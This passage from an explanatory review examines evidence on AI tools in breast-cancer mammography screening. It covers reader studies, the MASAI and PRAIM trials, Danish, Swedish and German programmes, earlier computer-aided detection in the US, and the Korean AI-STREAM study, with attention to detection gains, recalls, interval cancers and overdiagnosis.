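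The benefit depended on how the tool had classified the examination. The tool put 59 of the 75 cancers in the very high category, and readers' sensitivity for those cancers rose from 89.5% to 95.6% with AI. It rated four cancers intermediate, and readers recalled those women in 22 of 48 readings without AI and in 19 with it. Four cancers are too few to prove anything, but a lower score could plausibly lead readers to dismiss a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a test of wrong AI output in which readers' median sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points when the tool missed the cancer.

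With AI, readers also spent less time on examinations that the tool rated low (20 seconds instead of 25) and more on those it rated medium-high (47 seconds instead of 37). Low-rated examinations are much more common in real screening than in this test, so AI might save time in screening even though it saved none overall here.

### What the eye tracking adds

The researchers sorted missed cancers by how long the reader had looked at them. In a search error, the reader never looked at the cancer. In a recognition error, the reader looked for a second or less, and in a decision error, the reader looked for longer but still didn't recall the woman. Readers missed a cancer in 165 readings without AI and 115 with it. Multiplying these totals by the percentages in Gommers gives approximate counts for each type of error.

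| Type of miss | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | 21 | 10 |
| Recognition error | 50 | 24 |
| Decision error | 94 | 81 |

About three-quarters of the reduction came from cancers that readers had previously looked at little or not at all. The tool helped less with cancers that readers had examined and judged harmless. This shift in the types of error could be due to chance, but it fits with readers having spent longer looking at cancers.

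Looking at less of the breast may be a sign of efficiency, since experienced radiologists also cover less of an image than novices do. But it could lead readers to miss a cancer that the tool hadn't marked. Readers covered 7.5% of the breast area before they switched on the marks and 4.7% afterwards. This suggests they searched in their own way first, which may be why they got to the cancers no faster with AI.

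The main weakness of the test is that every radiologist read the mammograms without AI first, in an earlier study, and with AI at least 52 days later. Any benefit from having seen the images before would count as a benefit of AI. The researchers think this effect was small, because nobody had told the readers which women had cancer and because crossed studies have found similar gains. A technical error also hid the marks on two examinations and showed the wrong category for five others, but leaving out those seven did not change the results.

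### Other readers, and tomosynthesis

Less specialised readers have sometimes gained much more from AI than specialists. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a 2022 Korean test of Lunit INSIGHT MMG, in which AI raised the sensitivity of five general radiologists from 52% to 79% and that of five breast radiologists from 75% to 89%. Specificity barely changed in either group. In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, which tested only four readers, all four improved with AI, but the two trainees still did worst.

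Inexperienced radiologists don't always improve much with AI, however. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, from Singapore, reports AUCs of about 0.85 for trainee radiologists without AI and 0.93 for the AI alone, so the trainees had room to improve. With AI, the AUCs of the two trainee groups rose by only 0.01 and 0.03, and both gains could be due to chance. In the Dutch test, radiologists with more than ten years of experience gained as much as those with less.

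The evidence for tomosynthesis is less favourable. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 13 studies and found no significant improvement with AI for radiologists at any level of experience. The AI tools alone had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.88 for radiologists. The tools were more sensitive than radiologists with under five years of experience (88% against 76%), but only two studies included such readers.

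This analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit. A crossed study compares each radiologist's readings with and without AI, so it can detect an AUC gain of 0.02 or 0.03. Lyu and colleagues compared pooled averages, which are much less precise because the studies differed so widely. They rate their evidence as low to moderate certainty. Some individual tests report a benefit. Diagnostic Imaging's *Mammography Study* describes one in which AI cut 15 radiologists' reading time by nearly six seconds per examination.

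### The assisted reader against the AI alone

In several tests, the AI alone did at least as well as radiologists using it.

| Test | Radiologists alone (AUC) | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara, 2019 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Transpara, Dutch test | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Lunit, Korean breast radiologists | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Lunit, Korean general radiologists | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

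On the images in the Dutch test, the radiologists would have done better by following the tool alone. If they had recalled every woman it rated medium-high or very high, and nobody else, they would have caught 71 of the 75 cancers (95%) and recalled four of the 75 women without cancer (5%). Using their own judgement as well, they caught 87% of the cancers and recalled 9% of the women without cancer.

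A radiologist and a tool that make different mistakes could in principle do better together than either does alone. In the Australian test by Lewis and colleagues, the model missed two cancers and most readers missed four, but only one cancer was missed by both. To benefit from this, a radiologist has to know when to trust the tool, and the readers in the Dutch test had practised with theirs on only 10 to 20 examinations. Their doubts about the tool would also have made more sense in ordinary screening, where a high rating is less likely to mean cancer. Every woman with a very high rating in the Dutch test had cancer, compared with one in 14 women with Transpara's top score in MASAI.

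In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the Harvard vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe argues that the tool might be more useful for triage. In the Dutch data, it could have cleared half of the cancer-free women and missed none of the 75 cancers. But with so few cancers, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, which would mean three missed cancers in the earlier example of 10,000 screened women.

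The AI's advantage also shrinks in actual screening. Schiaffino and colleagues cite a review of 16 studies in which AI alone had a higher AUC than radiologists in reader tests, at 0.87 against 0.81 for ordinary mammograms and 0.90 against 0.79 for tomosynthesis. The two did about equally well when AI was compared with the decisions radiologists had made during screening. Radiologists may read better in practice, where they have more information. But the comparison with past decisions can also favour them, because a cancer that only the AI would have flagged may never have been found.

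### Why laboratory results may not carry over

Radiologists recall far more women without cancer in tests than in practice. Going by the figures in Gommers, the Dutch programme recalls about 1.6% of them, while the unaided readers in the Dutch test recalled 11%. Those readers knew that the set contained extra cancers, had no colleague to consult, and could not harm anyone by recalling too many women. They also lacked earlier images. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies find that earlier images reduce false alarms without affecting sensitivity. Some of the false alarms that AI prevents in a test without earlier images may therefore be ones that those images would have prevented anyway.

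*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) directly compared how well radiologists read mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory. Nine radiologists reread mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others new to them. They did better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and their clinic results varied less from one reader to the next. If radiologists already read better in practice than in tests, AI has less to add. But the study didn't involve AI, so it can't show how much smaller the benefit would be.

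The choice of cases is another widespread problem. *Transforming Breast Imaging* cites a review that rated 96% of studies of deep learning in mammography at high risk of bias, largely because their images were not representative. In the Dutch test, radiologists had already found 64 of the 75 cancers at screening, so the set contained relatively few of the cancers that screening misses.

Companies have been closely involved in many of these tests. ScreenPoint paid for the 2019 test of Transpara. *Concurrent use of AI helps radiologists on mammography*, by Ridley, reports that the 2020 study with the crossed design had a first author who worked for Therapixel, which makes the software. A vice president of iCAD was senior author of a tomosynthesis test with 24 readers, according to AuntMinnie's *AI enhances radiologist performance for DBT*. The Dutch Cancer Society and public research funds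 supported the eye-tracking test, while ScreenPoint supplied the software. The eye-tracking test found a larger gain in AUC than the test ScreenPoint paid for, so company funding is unlikely to explain the whole benefit. However, ScreenPoint began as a spin-off from the medical centre that ran the eye-tracking test, so that test was not fully independent of the company.

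## What happened when screening programmes with two readers added AI?

The studies in this section took place in working screening programmes in Sweden, Germany and Denmark, where, unlike in the laboratory tests, the readers' decisions determined which women came back for tests. All the programmes found between 4% and 29% more cancers with AI than without it. It is much less certain how many women benefited from the earlier diagnosis.

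### MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial

MASAI is the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women attended screening at four sites in south-west Sweden. Of these, 172 declined to take part, leaving 105,934. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report that the imaging system assigned each examination to a group at random after the X-rays, so neither the woman nor the person taking the images knew which group she was in. The 16 radiologists did know, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

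The control group had ordinary double reading. In the AI group, Transpara's score from 1 to 10 determined how many people read the mammogram and what they saw.

| Transpara score | Readers | What the readers saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, then marks |
| Highest 1% | Two | The same, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

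Readers first judged the images without the marks and then switched the marks on. The supplier had aimed for a tenth of examinations to score 10, but only 7.2% did. Another 368 examinations got no score and had ordinary double reading.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
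| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers, so there were only seven more false alarms. Readers in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, counting those at consensus meetings. These meetings were about equally common in both groups, so the reduction did not come from moving work into them.

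The radiologists often overruled the tool. Despite the instruction about the highest 1%, they recalled only 39% of those women.

The gain in detection grew during the trial. When Lång and colleagues analysed the first 80,000 women, screening had detected 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it, a 20% higher rate. Subtracting these from the final totals leaves 94 and 59 among the last 26,000 women, a 57% higher rate. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had got used to the tool and trusted it more. Chance could also explain the change, because the later counts are small.

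### Interval cancers and the 20% margin

MASAI mainly tested whether radiologists would miss more cancers if, for most women, one reader with AI replaced two without it. The researchers measured interval cancers and decided in advance to accept the new method only if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. This design is called a non-inferiority trial, and the 20% limit is its margin. Lång and colleagues chose the margin by weighing interval cancers against reading workload, so it allows a small loss of safety in return for a large saving in work.

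Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). To pass the test, the whole confidence interval had to be below 1.20, and it narrowly was. It would have had to be below 1.00 to show that AI reduced interval cancers. In a group with 93 interval cancers, the confidence interval corresponds to anything from about 33 fewer cancers to 17 more.

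The best estimate is therefore that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, but the trial did not establish that there was any reduction. If AI had no effect on interval cancers, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about four out of ten trials. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need roughly 1.1 million women, about eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

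Much of the publicity did not mention that the 12% reduction in later diagnoses was statistically nonsignificant. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which credits The Lancet as its source, states that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the same percentage and the two counts behind it, but no margin of error. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who was not involved in the trial, also treats the reduction as real. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by an expert panel, correctly calls it nonsignificant.

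The AI group also had fewer of the more worrying interval cancers: 75 invasive cancers against 89, 38 large ones against 48, and 43 of a subtype with a poorer outlook against 59. Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive. Chance alone would produce even the last difference, the largest in relative terms, in about one trial in nine.

The rise in sensitivity is better established (P = 0.031). Readers caught 338 of 420 cancers (80%) at screening with AI and 262 of 355 (74%) without it. Most of this improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, as there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. If the AI group had had 355 cancers in total, like the control group, its 82 interval cancers would have meant a sensitivity of 77%.

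### Which part of the AI made the difference?

The trial compared ordinary double reading with a package of several changes. The AI tool determined how many people read each mammogram, the readers saw its scores and marks, and they had a special instruction for the highest-scoring 1% of mammograms. The trial therefore can't show how much of the 29% gain came from triage and how much from the marks.

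Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed readers the scores, hoping to create "a beneficial bias". Readers who know that cancer is very rare among low-scoring examinations should raise fewer false alarms on those and look harder at high-scoring ones. The researchers contrast their result with two earlier studies from Sweden and Hungary, in which AI worked alongside a single reader and detection rose by only 4–5%. The difference may mean that scores and marks matter, but those studies also used different software.

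Better evidence may come from the same trial. Lång says in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) that her team is running the tool on the control group's mammograms, which it had never analysed. Examinations that score 10 had two human readers in both groups. If the readers with AI found more cancers among these examinations, the difference would be due to the scores, the marks and the recall instruction rather than triage. Among low-scoring examinations, the team can compare one reader who saw the score with two who didn't.

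MASAI used one AI tool and one model of mammography machine, and all the reading took place at one centre. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms. A programme with less experienced radiologists might get a different result if only one of them read most examinations. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the method.

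### PRAIM, the German study

PRAIM covered more than four times as many women as MASAI, but the researchers did not randomise them. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites could open each examination either in Vara's viewer, which included AI, or in their usual viewer, which did not. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compares 260,739 women for whom at least one reader used Vara's viewer with 201,079 for whom neither did. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two readers used Vara's viewer.

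Vara's viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations in the worklist, 57% of the total, as "normal" and alerted readers who judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal.

| What happened in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| The software classed the examination as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A reader judged it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| A reader accepted the alert and changed the verdict | 1,077 |
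| The consensus meeting recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

In the other 1,726 highly suspicious cases, no alert was needed because the radiologist using Vara's viewer had already found the images suspicious. Readers accepted just under half of the alerts they saw. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

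The 204 cancers were 12% of those found in the AI group. The researchers' claim that readers would otherwise have missed them is probably too strong, because each mammogram had a second, independent reader who may already have sent some of these women to the consensus meeting. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 women whose readers rejected the alert had cancer.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, 99 seconds on those classified as highly suspicious, and 30 seconds on the rest. These times do not show that AI made reading faster, because the researchers could measure time only in Vara's viewer, and radiologists would probably read easy mammograms faster than difficult ones even without tags.

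In the AI group, readers still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. In the control group, where readers did not use the AI viewer, they found 25 among 107,164, nearly twice the rate. The counts are small and not adjusted for differences between radiologists, but the gap could mean that some readers in the AI group looked less carefully at these examinations.

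The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the software had closed all the tagged cases without a human reading them. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. Like the GEMINI simulations, the calculation assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining mammograms in the same way.

### How the choice of viewer distorted PRAIM's figures

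The figures changed a good deal when the researchers adjusted for how the radiologists had used the software.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, crude | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, crude | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalls were 2.5% lower, though the difference in recalls could be due to chance.

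The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could see the normal tags before they chose a viewer. Some read all the tagged examinations quickly in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* gives two reasons for switching. Vara's viewer at first lacked synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four views together and helps with suspicious cases. Marks drawn in one viewer also did not display properly in another, which was awkward at consensus meetings if a colleague had used different software. As a result, the control group had a disproportionate share of the suspicious examinations, and so more cancers to find.

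In the published counts, readers found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations without a normal tag in the AI group and 12.5 in the control group. But these examinations made up only 41% of the AI group, compared with 47% of the control group, which hid much of the difference in overall detection rates. The crude rates were 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. With the same mix of tagged and untagged examinations in both groups, they would have been about 6.9 and 5.6.

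Some radiologists used the AI viewer much more than others, so the researchers also adjusted for these differences with a method called overlap weighting. For each examination, they estimated the probability that at least one reader would use the AI viewer, given who the readers were and whether the examination had a normal tag. They then weighted each examination in the AI group by the probability that neither reader would use the viewer, and each one in the control group by the probability that at least one would.

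Suppose two radiologists read 100 tagged examinations together and used the AI viewer for 90 of them. Each of those 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other ten gets 0.9, so the pair adds a total weight of nine to both the AI group and the non-AI group. If the pair had used AI for half of the examinations, they would add 25 to each group. If they had always used AI, their examinations would get no weight, because there would be no readings without AI to compare them with. The adjusted figures therefore mainly describe radiologists who used both viewers.

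The gap in recalls between the two groups disappears only after this adjustment for which radiologists did the reading. In the AI group, readers recalled more women both with a normal tag (12 per 1,000 against 11) and without one (92 against 70). Giving the groups the same mix of examinations, without adjusting for readers, would widen the gap to about 47 per 1,000 against 36. The evidence that AI increased detection is stronger than the evidence that it left recalls unchanged, because the detection gain appears with either adjustment.

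Overlap weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, a problem that randomisation would have mostly avoided. When the researchers tested their model on a pretend intervention with no effect, it estimated an average difference of 0.8%, close to the correct answer of zero. Other ways of adjusting for the readers gave similar results. Still, the team had to replace its original analysis after learning how the radiologists were using the viewers, and three of the researchers worked for Vara.

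### In-situ cancers and overdiagnosis

In PRAIM, more than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Its adjusted rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate of invasive cancer, which has spread into the surrounding tissue, rose from 4.8 to 5.2, but that increase could be due to chance.

Some in-situ cancers become invasive but others never cause trouble, so finding more of them may add to overdiagnosis and unnecessary treatment. Doctors can't usually tell which patients they have overdiagnosed, so researchers estimate the number by comparing large groups over many years. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports published estimates from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method.

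The 76 extra cancers in MASAI look more worth finding. Of these, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. None of the increase in ductal carcinoma in situ was in low-grade disease, the kind most likely to be harmless, and about half was in high-grade disease. The AI group had 58 more invasive cancers measuring up to 20 mm and four fewer larger ones, as expected with earlier detection. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group.

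However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grow slowly and have cells that look the most like normal ones. Hernström and colleagues emphasise that low-grade in-situ cancers did not increase, but slow-growing invasive cancers can also be overdiagnosed, especially in older women who may die of something else first.

The totals don't settle the question either. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance could explain some of the 65 extra diagnoses, but probably not all of them. Some women in the control group presumably have undiagnosed cancers that the next screening will find, and others may have cancers that would never have caused symptoms.

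The next screening round should help distinguish these explanations. If AI mostly brings diagnoses forward, doctors should find fewer cancers in the AI group next time, and the two groups' total numbers of cancers should move closer together. A surplus lasting many years would suggest overdiagnosis. Lång's team plans to study the next round, but the comparison will be clearest if both groups have their mammograms read the same way in that round.

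In-situ cancers were also the only type for which sensitivity did not improve. It was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without it. Readers with AI found more of these cancers at screening, but the number that appeared afterwards did not fall (seven in the AI group and four in the control group). These numbers are too small to show that the extra diagnoses were unnecessary, but they give no sign that finding more in-situ cancers at screening prevented later ones.

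MASAI appears to be the only study in this section that has published its interval cancers. PRAIM's researchers planned to count interval cancers after two to three years. They are particularly interested in the women whose readers rejected an alert. If few of these women later develop cancer, the readers were probably right to reject most of the alerts, but if many do, the programme missed a chance to find more cancers early.

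### Results from Stockholm, Copenhagen and western Germany

In MASAI and PRAIM, readers saw the AI tool's output while reading. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital that tested AI as an independent reader. Two radiologists and the AI tool Lunit INSIGHT MMG separately judged the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then count how many cancers each combination of readers would have found.

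| Who made the first judgement | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| AI only | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with AI increased detection by about 4% (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%), and recalls fell by 4%. This was well within the researchers' limit, which allowed a loss of up to 15% of cancers. They chose 15% because an earlier study had found a gap that size in sensitivity between the most and least sensitive quarters of radiologists.

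For the AI-only result, two radiologists still discussed every examination the tool flagged, so the study did not test AI making recall decisions by itself. The radiologists saw the AI's scores and outlines for every case they discussed, including those that only a colleague had flagged. The figure of 250 may therefore differ from what two radiologists would have found without AI. The study also doesn't show how many cancers all three readers missed, because women with three normal readings had no further tests. It can therefore compare the combinations of readers but can't give their sensitivity. Lunit partly funded the study.

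Researchers compared screening in Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, before and after the programme introduced AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 17% more cancers detected, 32% fewer false positives and 34% less reading work after the change. The share of recalled women who had cancer rose by 48%. These are the most favourable results for recalls in this section, but they also reflect any other changes between the two periods, such as in the staff, the equipment or the women attending. In MASAI, where the two groups attended at the same time, false positives did not fall.

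Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, kept both human readers and added Transpara. Any woman with a Transpara score of 10 went to the consensus meeting, even if both radiologists had judged her mammogram normal. Among 15,356 women at six sites in one German screening unit, this raised the number of cancers found from 105 to 115, an increase of 9.5%. Cases at consensus meetings rose from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838, so the programme recalled about 14 more women without cancer for each extra cancer found. In GEMINI, which also used AI as an extra reader, the figure was four.

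Nine of the ten extra cancers were invasive, all of a hormone-sensitive, relatively slow-growing type. The tool missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four triple-negative ones. Lehnen and colleagues calculate that if the tool had replaced one of the two radiologists, the programme would have detected the ten extra cancers but missed four or five others. Four of the ten extra cancers were lobular, a type that often has faint signs on a mammogram. But in MASAI, the AI group had fewer lobular cancers than the control group (31 against 40), so it isn't clear whether AI helps detect them.

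| Study | How it made the comparison | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Randomised groups | +29% | +8% | −44% |
| PRAIM, adjusted | Readers chose whether to use AI | +18% | −2.5% | No planned change |
| ScreenTrustCAD, AI as second reader | Same women, different combinations of readers | +4% | −4% | About half, before discussions |
| Denmark | Before and after | +17% | False positives −32% | −34% |
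| German third-reader study | Same women, with and without AI's flags | +9.5% | +22% | No saving, more consensus cases |

The gains seem larger where readers had AI information during the first reading, as in MASAI and PRAIM, than where AI only sent cases to a meeting. But the studies also differ in software, thresholds and normal recall rates, so this comparison can't show which arrangement is best.

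### Why two reviews from 2026 disagree

In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations and found no overall change in detection. The ratio of the detection rate with AI to the rate without it was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). Ciurescu and colleagues found ratios of 1.13 in three randomised or paired trials and 1.22 in five non-randomised studies of AI in use.

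The main reason is that most studies in the first review were simulations using old mammograms, and such simulations can hardly show a gain. A cancer that AI flags but both radiologists missed counts as a gain only if doctors diagnosed it later and the researchers included later diagnoses, but one that the radiologists found and AI missed always counts as a loss. In the largest simulation, of 275,900 examinations from Britain and Hungary, detection fell slightly with AI, from 10.1 to 9.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations.

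Sossavi and colleagues pooled two studies in which readers saw AI marks as they worked, and these results point the other way. Both studies compared actual screening before and after AI was introduced. Their pooled ratio was 1.31, but the confidence interval runs from 0.90 to 1.91. The review's search ended in January 2024, so it includes only the interim results from MASAI and none from PRAIM. Ciurescu and colleagues searched up to the end of 2025 and excluded simulations that lacked a real reading comparison.

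Their figures are less certain than a gain of "13% to 22%" suggests. The confidence interval for the three trials runs from 0.83 to 1.55, so the trials alone are compatible with detecting fewer cancers or many more. The interval for the non-randomised studies is narrower, from 1.08 to 1.37, but Ciurescu and colleagues warn that bias would also produce larger gains in such studies. PRAIM shows how easily bias can arise, although its known bias made AI look worse in the crude detection figures.

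MASAI's gain of 29% is larger than either of their averages, so weak study design can't fully explain the higher figures. The trials also tested different arrangements. MASAI gave readers the AI's scores and marks, while ScreenTrustCAD didn't show them the AI's assessment until the discussion. The separate results are more useful than an average of the two to a programme choosing between these arrangements.

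## Does AI help where only one radiologist reads each mammogram?

In the United States and South Korea, one radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to replace. AI gives the radiologist extra information, and a clinic would adopt it to find more cancers or recall fewer healthy women.

The results from Sweden and Germany don't carry over directly to single reading. A single reader has no colleague to catch a miss, so a good AI tool may help more. But there is no consensus meeting to filter out the tool's false alarms. In PRAIM, the German study, consensus meetings recalled only about half of the women whose readers had accepted an alert. A radiologist working alone would recall every woman whose alert they accepted, so the same alerts could have led to about twice as many recalls.

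### Computer-aided detection after 1998

American clinics have tried software for single readers before. The FDA approved the older marking software, computer-aided detection (CAD), in 1998. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) describe its spread in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. In 2001, radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients. CAD came to cost more than $400 million a year.

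Early support for CAD came from laboratory studies, which measured how often the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. Results in ordinary clinics were much worse. Researchers followed 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington State from 1998 to 2002, seven of which installed CAD during that time.

| At the seven facilities | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
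| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Share of detected cancers that were in situ | 28% | 37% |

The rise in sensitivity could be due to chance, because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. The rises in recalls and biopsies were too large to be due to chance. Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. The researchers estimated that finding one extra cancer with CAD meant recalling 157 more women and doing 15 more biopsies.

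A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres found smaller changes in the same direction. According to NEJM Clinician, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9% at the centres that introduced CAD, and sensitivity did not change.

Much of this early evidence came from film mammograms and from radiologists who were new to the software. Lehman and colleagues therefore examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the results, so inexperience doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

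The most worrying result is that the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD had a sensitivity of 89.6% without it and only 83.3% with it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis. These radiologists read only 45,990 examinations without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's average cancer rate. They may also have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms.

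*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a European randomised trial of 31,057 women that compared one reader using CAD with two readers. That comparison can show whether the software is a fair substitute for a second reader, but an American clinic needs to know whether its one reader does better with the software than without it.

### Too many marks, or marks that readers used badly?

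One explanation for CAD's failure is that it made too many false marks. In the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues discuss, CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, which would mean finding about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. The software would also have put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's mammograms. A radiologist who had to dismiss thousands of false marks could easily dismiss the mark on the extra cancer too.

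The other explanation is that radiologists came to rely on the marks when deciding where to look. Lehman and colleagues cite a laboratory test in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it.

The recall rates suggest that both explanations are partly right. Recalls rose at the seven facilities, as they would if radiologists acted on false marks. In the later data, radiologists recalled 8.7% of women when they used CAD and 9.1% when they didn't. By then they had probably learned to ignore most marks, including some correct ones. That would explain why CAD didn't help, but not why the same radiologists caught fewer cancers with it. If that loss was real, it is more likely that they relied on the marks. This evidence is indirect because neither study reports how radiologists responded to individual marks.

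Current AI tools have largely dealt with the first problem. CAD put an average of two to four false marks on each woman's mammogram, while the tool in the Korean study below flagged about 6% of women. Greater accuracy doesn't automatically solve the second problem, and it might encourage readers to rely on the tool more.

### AI-STREAM, the Korean study

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) tested a current AI tool in South Korea's national screening programme. It covered 24,543 women aged 40 or over who attended six university hospitals between February 2021 and December 2022. At each hospital, a breast specialist with more than ten years' experience read the mammograms.

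The specialist first read each examination without AI, using any earlier images from the past four years. They rated the suspicion of cancer on a seven-point scale, on which 3 or more meant a recall, and the study software locked the rating. The AI score then appeared automatically, with marks if it was 10 or higher. The specialist recorded a second rating and decided whether to recall the woman, taking both readings into account.

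In one case, the specialist rated a mammogram 2, which meant no recall. The tool then marked an area in the left breast with a score of 75. The specialist looked again, saw a faint asymmetry, raised the rating to 4 and recalled the woman. A biopsy showed an in-situ cancer that had just begun to invade the surrounding tissue.

General radiologists read most of South Korea's screening mammograms because the country has too few breast specialists. Chang and colleagues therefore asked general radiologists to read the stored images in the same two steps. These readings did not affect the women's care.

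| Reader | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, before seeing AI | 123 | 5.01 | 1,100 (4.48%) |
| Specialists, after seeing AI | 140 | 5.70 | 1,113 (4.53%) |
| General radiologists, before seeing AI | 95 | 3.87 | 1,548 (6.31%) |
| General radiologists, after seeing AI | 120 | 4.89 | 1,690 (6.89%) |
| AI alone | 128 | 5.21 | 1,535 (6.25%) |

The specialists found 13.8% more cancers after seeing the AI output, with only 13 more recalls. The general radiologists improved more, by 26.4%, but they also recalled 117 more women without cancer, or almost five for each extra cancer. Even with AI, they found slightly fewer cancers than the specialists had found without it, and they recalled about 50% more women. They would have done better to copy the tool, which found eight more cancers than they did with 155 fewer recalls. (The difference in cancers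 could be due to chance, but the difference in recalls is too large for that.)

### How much of the gain came from looking twice?

In AI-STREAM, specialists read each mammogram without AI and then again with it, so some of the 17 extra cancers may have come from the second look rather than from the AI. The specialists also knew they would get another chance, so they may have taken less care the first time than a radiologist whose first answer is final. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which information changed a reader's mind. A fairer test would have asked some readers to look a second time without AI.

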